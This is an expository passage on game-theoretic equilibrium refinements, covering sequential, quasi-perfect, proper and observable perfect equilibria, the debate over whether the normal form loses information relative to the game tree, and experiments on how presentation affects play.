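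In Guess-the-Ace, a game from Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, a dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game, with no money changing hands, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 does best to end the game, so any answer player 2 plans to give is part of a Nash equilibrium, including "yes", which is right one time in 52. If any off-path belief is allowed, player 2 can justify "yes" by believing that the ace is on top. Sequential equilibrium excludes this belief by requiring consistency. Player 1 hasn't seen the card, so any strategy that sometimes makes the offer makes it equally often whatever the card is, and the probability of the ace stays at 1/52. In the only sequential equilibrium, player 2 plans to answer "no".

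Defining consistent beliefs by limits is harder to justify than to use. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, meaning roughly that some alternative strategies would produce them through Bayes' rule. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, disproved the claim and suggested that this cast doubt on consistency. They raised a similar doubt about sequential rationality, since a player who has just seen a move that the equilibrium rules out may wonder whether the others will return to the equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg think consistency is more natural than Kreps and Ramey suggested, citing later work by Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny.

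### Replying to a bet that never comes

Kuhn poker has such an off-path decision. In the optimal strategy with a = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, so player 2 never has to answer one. In equilibrium, player 2 must still plan to call a bet exactly one time in three when holding a queen.

The reason is what player 1 could do instead. If player 2, when holding a queen, calls with probability c and otherwise plays optimally, player 1's average payoffs are as follows.

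| Player 1's card | Check | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −(1 + 3c)/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 1 + c/2 |

Player 1 gains by bluffing with a jack if c is below 1/3, and by betting a king if c is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, betting either card is no better than checking. So this off-path instruction works as a deterrent, much like the threat to go right in the two-move game.

Here, though, player 2 can have a good reason to carry out the threat. With a queen, calling a bet is exactly as good as folding when the bettor has a jack with probability 1/4. Calling one time in three is therefore a best reply if and only if player 2 believes that is the probability.

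In the equilibria where a is greater than 0, player 1 bets a jack with probability a and a king with probability 3a, so Bayes' rule gives this figure of 1/4. At a = 0, player 1 never bets either card, and the rule gives 0/0. But if player 1 bets by accident, with a tiny probability ε when holding a jack and 3ε when holding a king, the belief is 1/4 for every ε and remains 1/4 in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. The equilibrium with a = 0 is therefore sequential.

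Player 2's belief has to be 1/4 because no other belief leaves player 2 willing to mix calling and folding. Consistency alone would allow other beliefs. If accidental bets were equally likely with either card, for example, the limiting belief would be 1/2, and player 2 should call every time. In the two-move game, no belief could make going right a best reply.

Sequential rationality also rules out some Nash equilibria of Kuhn poker. When a = 1/3, player 1 always bets a king, so a Nash equilibrium allows player 1 to plan to fold a king to a bet after checking. Player 2 can't take advantage of this plan, because player 1 never checks a king. But calling with a king would win 2 whatever card player 2 holds, while folding would lose 1, so no sequential equilibrium includes this plan.

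Some strange beliefs satisfy both conditions. Peck's example is the beer and quiche game, in which player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Player 2 sees which breakfast player 1 chooses and then decides whether to fight, which benefits player 2 only if player 1 is weak. Neither type of player 1 wants a fight, but the strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. In one equilibrium both types have quiche, because player 2 would take beer as a sign of weakness and fight. But a weak player 1 gets 3 from quiche in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, so only a strong player 1 could gain by switching. Peck argues that player 2 should therefore take beer as a sign of strength, but the definition doesn't require this.

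### Why it still matters when the value is safe

In the two-move game, the threat cuts player 1's payoff from 4 to 2. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives the same value and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, call such a strategy the optimal defensive strategy because it gives the best worst-case payoff. A player who cares only about this guarantee can ignore what the strategy prescribes at points that equilibrium play never reaches.

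The guarantee is a low standard against an opponent who makes mistakes. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) quotes an example from a later paper by Koller and Pfeffer. Suppose player 1 is sure of winning $1 against an optimal opponent, but the actual opponent makes a mistake that lets player 1 win $10,000 immediately. An "optimal" strategy may still carry on and collect the $1. Miltersen and Sørensen write that such a player "will gladly give back any 'gift'" from the opponent.

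Koller and Pfeffer noticed this in strategies that their software computed. The software used a method by Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel that solves the game with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, without writing out the normal form. Gambit, another game theory program, used the same method on Guess-the-Ace and produced the strategy in which player 2 answers "yes".

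The problem also appears in situations that arise on the equilibrium path. Miltersen and Sørensen added a raise of one more unit to Kuhn poker. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, player 1 always checks with the highest card. Player 2 bluffs with the lowest card one time in three, and player 1 then calls instead of raising. Player 1 can't lose the showdown, so a raise could only help. But a sensible player 2 would fold to the raise, so raising and calling are worth the same against correct play.

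This equilibrium is sequential. Under sequential rationality, a player exploits mistakes the opponent has already made but assumes the opponent will make none in the future. Getting the raise also requires excluding weakly dominated plans. In Guess-the-Ace that exclusion would be enough by itself, since "no" weakly dominates "yes". But Miltersen and Sørensen show that exclusion alone can fail if player 1 may add a second $1,000 after the answer, because player 2 could then hope that the extra money comes only after a "yes". Sequential equilibrium rules out this hope, since player 1 would have no reason to pay.

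### Making every action possible

Miltersen and Sørensen wanted a method that avoids both faults, so they aimed for a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a concept Eric van Damme introduced in 1984. Each player in such an equilibrium allows for a small chance that opponents make mistakes, including future ones, but ignores the chance of making future mistakes themselves.

The original linear program describes a strategy by giving each sequence of a player's own actions a weight, equal to the product of the probabilities of those actions. The probability that player 1 calls after checking a king is the weight of "check, call" divided by the weight of "check". If player 1 never checks a king, both weights are zero and the division gives 0/0. The program can therefore find an optimal set of weights without determining what player 1 should do after checking a king.

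The fix is to require every sequence of d actions to have a weight of at least εᵈ, where ε is a tiny positive number. Every information set can then occur, so a bad choice at any of them lowers the player's expected payoff at least slightly. Miltersen and Sørensen solve the program with ε left as a symbol. Each action's probability is then a ratio of two polynomials in ε, and its limit as ε goes to zero is the probability in the final strategy. The division has to come before the limit, because weights that return to zero would otherwise give 0/0.

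This version uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that works well in practice but can take exponential time in the worst case. A preliminary implementation took 6 seconds to find a sequential equilibrium of Kuhn poker with a raise, while Gambit's existing procedure for sequential equilibria took 75. For two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, Miltersen and Sørensen also give a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. It sets ε to a specific number, but one so small that the method is impractical.

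The minimum applies to whole sequences so that players don't have to worry about their own later slips. They do have to under Selten's 1975 concept, now called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which gives every single action a small minimum probability. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with a player who can take a safe payoff of 0, or make a risky move and then choose between 0 and losing $1,000. Under Selten's concept, the player always takes the safe payoff, in case they slip at the next move. A quasi-perfect player trusts themselves to choose 0 and may take either route.

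Even a quasi-perfect equilibrium can fail to take full advantage of an opponent's mistake. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives an example called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may openly give her another penny, though he has no good reason to. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift and always guesses heads if she does. Bob can't profit from this, because giving the gift costs him 1 penny even if Alice then guesses wrong, while giving nothing costs him 1/2 on average. But after a gift, guessing at random would guarantee Alice an average of 1½ pennies, while always guessing heads guarantees only 1.

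Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, excludes the fixed guess by assuming that players make large mistakes far less often than small ones. If Alice always guesses heads after a gift, the gift costs Bob 2 pennies when the coin is heads up but only 1 when it is tails up. So she should expect tails and change her guess. The same argument applies to any bias, so only a random guess is stable. Miltersen and Sørensen compute proper equilibria of zero-sum games with a series of linear programs, again in polynomial time.

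### Allowing only for the mistakes one has seen

All these refinements require some theory of how opponents make mistakes. Ganzfried (2022) argues in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that the usual refinements assume too many mistakes. If an opponent makes a bet that no rational player would make, at least one assumption about that opponent is false, but that doesn't mean the opponent might make any move with any hand, including moves nobody has observed.

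Ganzfried's example is a small poker game. Each player antes 0.50, which makes a pot of 1. Player 1 is equally likely to get a winning or a losing hand, knows which it is, and may check, bet 1 or bet 2. Player 2 can only call or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets 2 with a winning hand and bets 2 two-thirds of the time with a losing hand. Player 2 calls a bet of 2 a third of the time. Player 1 never bets 1, so player 2's reply to that bet is off the equilibrium path.

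Let α be the probability that player 2 calls a bet of 1. With a winning hand, player 1 earns an extra 2/3 on average by betting 2 and an extra α by betting 1, so betting 1 earns 2/3 − α less. With a losing hand, player 1 averages 0 by checking and 1 − 2α by betting 1, so betting 1 earns 2α − 1 less. If either difference were negative, player 1 would switch to betting 1. Any α from 1/2 to 2/3 is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium.

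Trembling-hand perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium both make player 1 bet 1 with at least a tiny probability with each hand. If player 2 calls this bet with a probability α strictly between 1/2 and 2/3, the bet is a mistake with either hand, so player 1 makes it as rarely as allowed, and equally often with both. The bettor then has a losing hand with probability 1/2. Player 2 is indifferent about calling when that probability is 1/3, so at 1/2 player 2 should always call, which contradicts α being less than 2/3. The bet stops being a mistake with a winning hand only at α = 2/3. Player 1 may then make it twice as often with that hand as with a losing one, which lowers the probability of a losing hand to 1/3. So these refinements select α = 2/3.

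An observable perfect equilibrium requires only that player 1 bets 1 with some small total probability, since player 2 has seen only the bet. Player 1 can then put all of that probability on whichever hand makes the bet a smaller mistake. If α is above 5/9, that is the winning hand, and player 2 should fold. If α is below 5/9, it is the losing hand, and player 2 should call. At α = 5/9, the mistake loses 1/9 with either hand, so player 1 can split the probability in the proportion that keeps player 2 indifferent between calling and folding.

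Proper equilibrium isn't among the concepts Ganzfried compares, but it also gives 5/9 in this game, because it too lets both mistakes stay comparably likely only if they lose the same amount. Ganzfried's method is more practical, though, because player 2 doesn't have to prepare for every possible mistake in advance. Player 2 can instead solve one linear program after each surprising move, allowing only for mistakes consistent with the play so far. The result is still a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it keeps the guarantee.

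Ganzfried also considers a more psychological argument for α = 1/2. Someone who bets 1 probably doesn't realize that 2 is better, so player 2 could reply as if 1 were the largest bet allowed. The best reply depends on which hands people bet 1 with. If they usually have losing hands, player 2 wins more by calling two times in three. If they usually have winning hands, player 2 loses less by calling half the time. The rules of the game don't determine which is true, and Ganzfried says a player who has records of how opponents play should use them instead of relying on equilibrium alone.

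## Is anything lost in principle when a game tree is reduced to a table?

The definitions of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium refer to subgames and information sets, so theorists need a game tree to apply them. Selten, like Kreps and Wilson, therefore treated the tree as the real description of a game and the table of complete plans as an incomplete summary. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued instead that the table contains everything a rational player needs, and that a test for good equilibria is faulty if it gives different answers for two trees with the same table.

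Both sides agree that the table preserves the game's value and Nash equilibria, but they disagree about whether it contains enough information to separate sensible equilibria from those that rely on empty threats.

### What the tree seems to add

In a game from Hillas and Kohlberg, the tree seems indispensable. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives each player 3, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or hand the move back to player 1, who chooses between 0 each and 2 each.

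| | Player 2: stop | Player 2: hand back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stop** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1: continue, then choose 0** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: continue, then choose 2** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If we work backward, player 1 would choose 2 over 0 at the last move, so player 2 should hand the move back and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 should therefore stop at once and take 3. But the table has other equilibria in which player 1 stops and player 2 plans to stop up to half the time, since continuing then gives player 1 an average of at most 3. Player 2's plan to stop makes sense only if player 1 might choose 0 over 2 at the last move.

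Weak dominance identified the empty threat in the earlier two-move game, but it doesn't help here. In the middle row, player 2 does better by stopping than by handing back, so stopping isn't weakly dominated. Player 1's plan to stop isn't weakly dominated either.

Selten concluded that the normal form does not adequately represent the tree, and replaced it with what he called the agent normal form. In this table, a separate agent with the same payoffs as the original player decides at each information set. In the example, one agent of player 1 makes the opening move and another makes the last one. Choosing 0 is weakly dominated for the second agent, so player 2 has no reason to stop.

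Kreps and Wilson objected more broadly that the normal form doesn't directly show what a player would know or believe in situations that never arise.

### Sending instructions

The case for the table goes back to von Neumann's idea of a complete plan. Suppose a poker player can't attend a game and sends someone with a written plan of this kind. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a rational player would write down exactly what they would do in person, because each instruction applies only if a particular event has happened. If both players send plans, they are playing the game in the table.

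Game theorists use the term "sufficiency of the normal form" for the claim that nothing is lost in principle when a game tree is reduced to a table. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, argues against the claim and notes that Roger Myerson attributes its traditional defence to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

The argument that the table loses nothing is weakest off the equilibrium path, where a bad instruction doesn't lower a player's payoff because play never reaches it. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted to fix this by setting stricter conditions on the plans in the table, without going back to the tree.

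They also pointed to trees that differ only in how they present a decision. In the early 1950s, F. B. Thompson and Norman Dalkey studied changes to a tree that leave each player's decision problem the same. The main ones are these:

- If two players move without seeing each other's choice, the tree may show either of them moving first.
- If a player makes two choices in a row and learns nothing in between, the tree may combine them into one.
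- The rules may ask a player for a choice that makes no difference, provided the player can't tell whether it does.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that certain changes to a game tree can turn it into another tree if and only if the two have the same reduced normal form. They also note that these changes can create or destroy subgame-perfect and sequential equilibria.

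The earlier two-move game, in which player 2 threatened to go right if player 1 continued, shows how a sequential equilibrium can appear even though the table stays the same. Suppose player 2 must now put "left" or "right" in a sealed envelope before learning whether player 1 has ended the game. Player 2's decision no longer starts a subgame, and a player 2 who expects player 1 to end the game loses nothing by writing "right", so the equilibrium based on the empty threat is now sequential.

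It's hard to believe that the envelope should make a rational player 2 more willing to go right. Player 2's choice matters only if player 1 has continued, and in that case left is better, so player 2 should choose left in both versions.

### One choice or two

Kohlberg and Mertens also gave an example in which a sequential equilibrium disappears. Player 1 chooses T, M or B. T ends the game with a payoff of 2 for each player. If player 1 chooses M or B, player 2 then chooses L or R without knowing which. The number x is between 1 and 2.

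| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1: M** | 3, 3 | x, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 chooses T and player 2 plans to play R. Against R, player 1 gets 2 from T, x from M and 1 from B, so T is best. Player 2 never has to move in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should believe if their turn does come. If they believe player 1 chose M with probability m, their expected payoff is 3m from L and 1 − m from R. R is therefore a best reply if m is at most 1/4, and consistency allows any such belief.

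Player 1's choice can be split in two. Player 1 first decides whether to take T and, if not, chooses between M and B, again without player 2 seeing which. Player 1 learns nothing between the two decisions, so this is one of the inessential changes, and the reduced table is the same.

But rejecting T now starts a subgame. In that subgame, M is better than B for player 1 whatever player 2 does, because 3 > 0 and x > 1. Player 2 should therefore expect M and choose L, and player 1 should reject T to get 3. The equilibrium with T and R has disappeared, although player 1 has the same three options and player 2 has the same information as before.

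Supporters of the tree can reply that the two trees differ in the mistakes players can make. In the second tree, a player who rejects T by accident can still pick M at the next decision. In the first tree, a single slip could lead directly to B. The extra decision therefore changes the game if players can slip. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory allows for slips by assigning a small error probability to every move, and Hillas and Kohlberg quote Robert Aumann's remark that "True rationality requires 'noise'".

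Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They prefer to include any possible mistakes in the game, with their probabilities, and then analyze that game. Their approach is more general, since it also covers games without mistakes. But the modeller must know how often each mistake occurs, and theories of small mistakes are attractive mainly when nobody knows that.

### Rarer mistakes for higher stakes

Myerson's proper equilibrium can give sensible off-path behaviour from the table alone. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every plan has positive probability. If one of a player's plans is strictly worse than another, given the others' strategies, the worse plan has at most ε times the probability of the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero.

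In the game with T, M and B, B is always worse for player 1 than M, so in an ε-proper equilibrium B is at most ε times as likely as M. If player 2 has to move, they should then be almost certain that player 1 chose M, and should choose L. The equilibrium with T and R therefore isn't proper, and the table alone is enough to show this. In the stopping game above, choosing 0 at the end is worse for player 1 than choosing 2, so a proper equilibrium also has player 2 handing the move back.

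Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table is quasi-perfect in every tree with that table, and Kohlberg and Mertens proved a similar result for sequential equilibrium. A proper equilibrium is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of strategies that give every plan some probability and make any plan that does worse than another at most ε times as likely. Suppose a player's plan allows play to reach an information set where they move, in any of these trees, but continues badly from there. Replacing only that continuation with the best one available does strictly better overall, because the opponents use all their plans with some probability and so play sometimes reaches the information set. The original plan is therefore at most ε times as likely as the revised one, and as ε shrinks, the probability of a bad continuation, given that play has reached the information set, goes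 to zero.

The strongest result in favour of the table is that a single calculation gives a strategy that makes sense in every tree with that table, however the tree splits or orders the moves.

*How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1997) states that a strategy profile is proper if and only if it is quasi-perfect in every tree with the same table. In *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, Hillas showed that the "if" part holds only when the same sequence of small mistakes is used for all the trees.

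In the counterexample, plans W and X are both better for player 2 than plan Y. Properness requires player 2 to choose Y much less often than either. But in one possible tree, player 2 first decides whether to choose W and, if not, chooses between X and Y. Choosing W may be a mistake, because X is better. Quasi-perfection then limits how often player 2 makes each mistake, but doesn't require Y to be rarer than W. Trees that put player 2's choices in a different order leave a similar gap.

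### What a surprising move says about the player

Proper equilibrium still allows some equilibria that seem unreasonable. An example is the game with T, M and B when x is changed to 0, using the tree in which player 1 first accepts or rejects T.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1: M** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

M no longer dominates B, so B and R form an equilibrium of the subgame, with a payoff of 1 for each player. Player 1 can do better by taking T, so T, with B and R in the subgame, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This equilibrium is also proper. Against R, player 1 loses 1 by choosing B instead of T and 2 by choosing M, so B is the smaller mistake and player 2 is right to expect it.

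But player 2 can reason differently on finding that player 1 has rejected T. Player 1 has given up a certain payoff of 2. B could never give more than 1, while M could give 3. If player 1 rejected T on purpose, they must have meant to choose M, so player 2 should choose L. Player 1 can predict this and should reject T.

This is forward induction, which draws conclusions from the assumption that the other player's past moves were rational, whereas backward induction assumes only that their future moves will be rational. Hillas and Kohlberg make the argument with a similar game, and Peck's claim that beer is a sign of strength in the beer and quiche game is another example.

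Player 2's inference depends on player 1 having rejected T deliberately. A player 1 who expects R has no reason to reject T, and if they reject it by accident, they should then choose B. So player 2 has to decide whether player 1 rejected T by accident, as the theory of small mistakes assumes, or because they expected L, as forward induction assumes.

The same conclusion can be reached without interpreting player 1's motives. Suppose player 1 has a fourth plan, Y, which selects T with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4. Player 1 could already randomize this way, so Y adds nothing new. Y gives each player an average of 2¼ against L and 1½ against R.

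Now suppose player 1 first accepts or rejects T and, after rejecting it, chooses between M, B and Y. In the subgame after the rejection, Y gives player 1 more than B against both L (2¼ versus 0) and R (1½ versus 1), so a rational player 1 never chooses B. If player 2 has to move, then either player 1 or the random device chose M. In both cases player 2 should choose L, so player 1 should choose M. Backward induction now gives the answer that previously required forward induction.

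So anyone who accepts backward induction, and that adding a row equivalent to a mixture of existing rows doesn't change the game, has to reject the equilibrium with T and R. The example also shows a weakness of proper equilibrium, because the equilibrium with T and R is proper in the three-row table but not in the four-row table, where Y is a smaller mistake than B and sometimes leads to M.

Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, generalize this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Their three axioms require that every solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and that solutions not change when irrelevant plans or irrelevant players are added to the game. They describe the last two as ruling out framing effects, in which people react differently to the same information depending on how it is presented. They prove that, for any number of players and almost all payoffs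 in a tree with perfect recall, only stable outcomes can satisfy the axioms. Roughly, a set of equilibria is stable if every slight change in the probabilities of mistakes leaves some equilibrium close to the set. Kohlberg and Mertens introduced the idea, and Govindan and Wilson use Mertens's later version.

The theorem requires a careful definition of an irrelevant plan. Suppose player 1 has only one plan, and player 2 gets 2 from either L or R. Now add a second plan that is always worse for player 1, and against which player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R. Player 1 will never use it, but a cautious player 2 now has a reason to choose L. Govindan and Wilson count a new dominated plan as irrelevant only if the other players can treat it as equivalent to plans that player 1 already had. The new plan would qualify if player 2 got 2 from both L and R against it.

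### Why the answer may have to be a set

Another game from Kohlberg and Mertens, which Hillas and Kohlberg also discuss, shows that no method of choosing a single equilibrium can satisfy both backward induction and indifference to added mixtures. In this zero-sum game, player 1 can either choose T and take 1 unit from player 2, or reject T and play matching pennies for 2 units. In matching pennies, player 1 chooses M or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 1 wins with M against L or B against R. After rejecting T, player 1 can also choose Y, which gives the result of T with probability α and otherwise counts as M.

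Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses L. Then B averages 2 − 4q, and Y averages (3α − 2) + (4 − 4α)q. Player 2 wants to keep player 1's best average in the subgame as low as possible, which requires making these two equal:

q = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α).

q is 1/2 when α is 0 and 5/12 when α is 1/2. Backward induction gives a different answer for every α, but dropping the redundant mixture Y leaves all these trees with the same reduced table.

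Player 1 takes T in every case, because the subgame is worth less than 1. T is best whenever q is between 1/4 and 3/4. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that theorists shouldn't insist on a single equilibrium. It may be enough to specify this range for q, since that is all player 1 needs to know. They make the same point about the stopping game at the start of this section, in which player 1 should stop as long as player 2 would stop no more than half the time. They admit that their argument is incomplete and runs into difficulties with more than two players.

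This position is coherent, but unlike the tree, it doesn't specify which of the acceptable plans Player 2 should use if they have to move after all.

### Getting the tree back from the table

Some theorists have tried to settle the dispute by finding the tree's structure in the table. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, identify a property called strategic independence. A player has this property for a set of an opponent's plans if the player can change their response to those plans without affecting the results against the opponent's other plans.

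In Kuhn poker, player 2 can change their response to a bet without changing their response to a check. In the game with T, M and B, player 2's choice makes no difference against T, so player 2 can choose between L and R as if player 1 had ruled out T. The table therefore contains an information set for player 2 and a subgame with the plans M, B, L and R, even when the original tree had no such subgame.

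Mailath and colleagues use these structures to define versions of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and forward induction entirely in the reduced table. With x between 1 and 2, the subgame in the table is enough to rule out T and R, whether player 1 makes one choice or two. A companion paper, *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994), gives a condition for when a single tree can represent all such situations in a table, and an algorithm that finds the tree if there is one.

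*Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) starts from the tree, using a concept that allows slight changes in payoffs and a small probability that a player follows some fixed behaviour instead of trying to win. For almost all payoffs, this concept selects the same equilibria as applying Selten's idea of small mistakes directly to the table.

All this depends on reading equal entries in a table correctly. Two entries may be equal because the two combinations of plans lead to the same ending, or because different endings have the same payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger remove the second possibility by putting endings in the table instead of payoffs. Their example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. If player 1 stops, the game reaches ending 1. If player 1 continues and player 2 stops, it reaches ending 2. If both continue,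 player 1 chooses between endings 3 and 4. Merging player 1's two plans that stop immediately gives the following table.

| | Player 2: stop | Player 2: continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stop** | ending 1 | ending 1 |
| **Player 1: continue, then ending 3** | ending 2 | ending 3 |
| **Player 1: continue, then ending 4** | ending 2 | ending 4 |

No tree has this table as its full normal form. Player 2 has two plans, so they must have one decision with two options. Player 1 has three plans, so they must have one decision with three options, since two separate decisions would give at least four plans. If player 1 moves first and the game has only four endings, two of player 1's options must end the game immediately. Two rows would then have a single ending each, but only one does. If player 2 moves first, one column must have a single ending, and neither does.

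Hiding player 1's move from player 2 doesn't solve the problem. Player 1 could choose at the start between stopping, "continue with 3" and "continue with 4", and player 2 could then move without knowing which continuation player 1 chose. But this tree has five endings, because player 2 can stop after either continuation. The two endings where player 2 stops would look like one only if both players valued them equally.

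Kuhn poker has the same feature. If player 1 had to choose among the three merged plans for a card at the start, "check, check" would become two different endings, one for each reply player 1 had planned to a bet that player 2 never made.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger conclude that reconstructing the tree takes information about how the table was reduced, which casts doubt on whether the reduced table is sufficient. This is a problem for anyone who regards the reduced table as the game itself. It is a weaker objection to Kohlberg and Mertens's main claim, because it doesn't provide two trees with the same reduced table in which a rational player should act differently. The full table, which keeps the duplicate plans, does belong to a tree, the centipede.

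Supporters of both the table and the tree usually assume that players care only about how the game ends. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, gives an example where this assumption fails. In it, you are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave. If you think she would have shouted had you stayed, you prefer to slam the door; otherwise, you prefer to leave quietly. Your preference between the two endings therefore depends on what you think Barbara would have done in a situation that never arose.

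A tree with payoffs only at its endings can't represent this preference, but a table can, because it has separate columns for a Barbara who would shout and one who wouldn't, and the payoffs for leaving can differ between them. Reducing the table would be a mistake only if it merged plans that you care about separately.

Perea also finds that, in some three-player games, assuming that payoffs can be written at the endings is a stronger assumption than assuming that the player cares only about the endings. The two assumptions are equivalent in a two-player game with perfect recall, such as Kuhn poker, provided that the player maximizes expected utility and no plan is weakly dominated.

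### Do people play the tree and the table alike?

In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson tested whether presentation matters by giving people two-person decision problems both as trees and as tables. All the games had the same equilibrium outcomes, but the presentation significantly affected which strategies people chose.

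One possible reason to keep the tree is that it makes the reasoning easier to organize. *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game* proves that, for games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated plans, the elimination is equivalent to backward induction in some tree. But the tree shows how to carry out the elimination, and the table doesn't. In the stopping game, someone looking at the tree can start at the end, while someone looking at the table has to notice first that choosing 0 at the end is never better than choosing 2, and only then that player 2 should hand the move back.

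The question also matters for experiments that use the strategy method, which Selten proposed in 1967. Participants submit a plan for the whole game instead of making decisions as they arise, which shows researchers what people would do in situations that rarely occur. Participants often choose from the reduced list of plans, so the method relies on the reduced table and the tree being equivalent in practice.

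Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey found evidence that reducing a game tree to a table can change how people play, using data that García-Pola and colleagues published in 2020. The participants played centipede games, in which players take turns either passing, which usually increases the total at stake, or ending the game by taking the larger share. Some participants made each decision when their turn came. Others chose in advance the turn at which they would take, or chose always to pass. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, reports that the two groups behaved differently.

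Lin and Palfrey explain this with a version of the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong developed for simultaneous games in 2004. In that model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level-0 players choose each option with equal probability. Level-1 players give the best reply to level-0 players, and higher levels give the best reply to a mixture of all the levels below them. In the version for game trees, level-0 players randomize separately at each decision.

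Battigalli gives a small example of how presentation can matter. Player 1 can end the game, giving each player 2, or continue. Player 2 can then end the game with 0 each, or continue to a second choice between 7 each and 0 each. A rational player 2 would continue and choose 7 each, so player 1 should continue. But a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random.

| How player 2 chooses | Chance of 7 | Average from continuing | Level-1 player 1 |
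|---|---|---|---|
| two decisions, one after the other | 1/4 | 7/4 | ends the game |
| one decision among three options | 1/3 | 7/3 | continues |

Merging player 2's two decisions into one is the same kind of inessential change that Kohlberg and Mertens used. It changes what a level-1 player does, even though player 2's options and payoffs stay the same.

The full table gives the same prediction as the tree. It has four plans for player 2, since a plan to end the game must also say what player 2 would have chosen next, and only one of the four leads to 7. The prediction changes when the two plans that end the game are merged, because a player who chooses uniformly then picks the plan leading to 7 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. Battigalli shows in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* that this difference in counting explains the whole discrepancy.

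In a centipede game where each player has three turns, a level-0 player who randomizes turn by turn takes at the first turn with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and at the third with probability 1/8, and always passes with probability 1/8. A level-0 player who picks at random from the four reduced plans chooses each with probability 1/4. A level-1 opponent therefore has more reason to keep passing when both players choose plans in advance.

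Battigalli shows that, for trees in which players see all earlier moves, the model's predictions for the tree and the reduced table agree for all payoffs if and only if, for each player, every reduced plan stands for the same number of full plans. This always holds if nobody moves more than once in a play of the game. In Kuhn poker, player 1's reduced plans stand for different numbers of full plans. For each card, "bet" stands for two full plans, while "check and fold" and "check and call" stand for one each. A level-0 player 1 would bet half the time in the tree but only a third of the time when choosing from the reduced list.

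Evidence that people respond to how a game is presented does not refute the claim that the table is sufficient for rational play, because it is compatible with the view that they should not respond this way. Hillas and Kohlberg say explicitly that their invariance requirements concern which behaviour is self-enforcing and are not predictions of what people will actually do.

Experiments can, however, test the premise about written instructions, which assumes that players want the same things during the game as they did beforehand. Battigalli points out that the strategy method isn't valid if people's preferences are inconsistent over time, for example for psychological reasons. Someone might plan to accept an unfair offer and then reject it out of anger when it arrives. Their plan and live decision would differ even with perfect reasoning, and the payoffs in the table wouldn't describe what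 they want once they receive the offer.

The evidence also matters to a rational player whose opponents aren't fully rational. The level-1 player in Battigalli's example maximizes their average payoff given a belief about player 2, and that belief reasonably depends on how player 2 sees the choice. If player 2 really does pick at random from the options they see, player 1 earns more on average by ending the game when player 2 makes two decisions, and by continuing when player 2 makes one.

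## What is private information worth when using it gives it away?

A player with a king in Kuhn poker wants to bet it, but the opponent can draw conclusions from the bet. The hand ends within three moves, so revealing information matters only briefly. It matters much more when the same secret stays in play for hundreds of rounds. A one-shot model, in which each player picks a single action, counts what a player gains immediately by using a secret but leaves out what the player loses later by revealing it.

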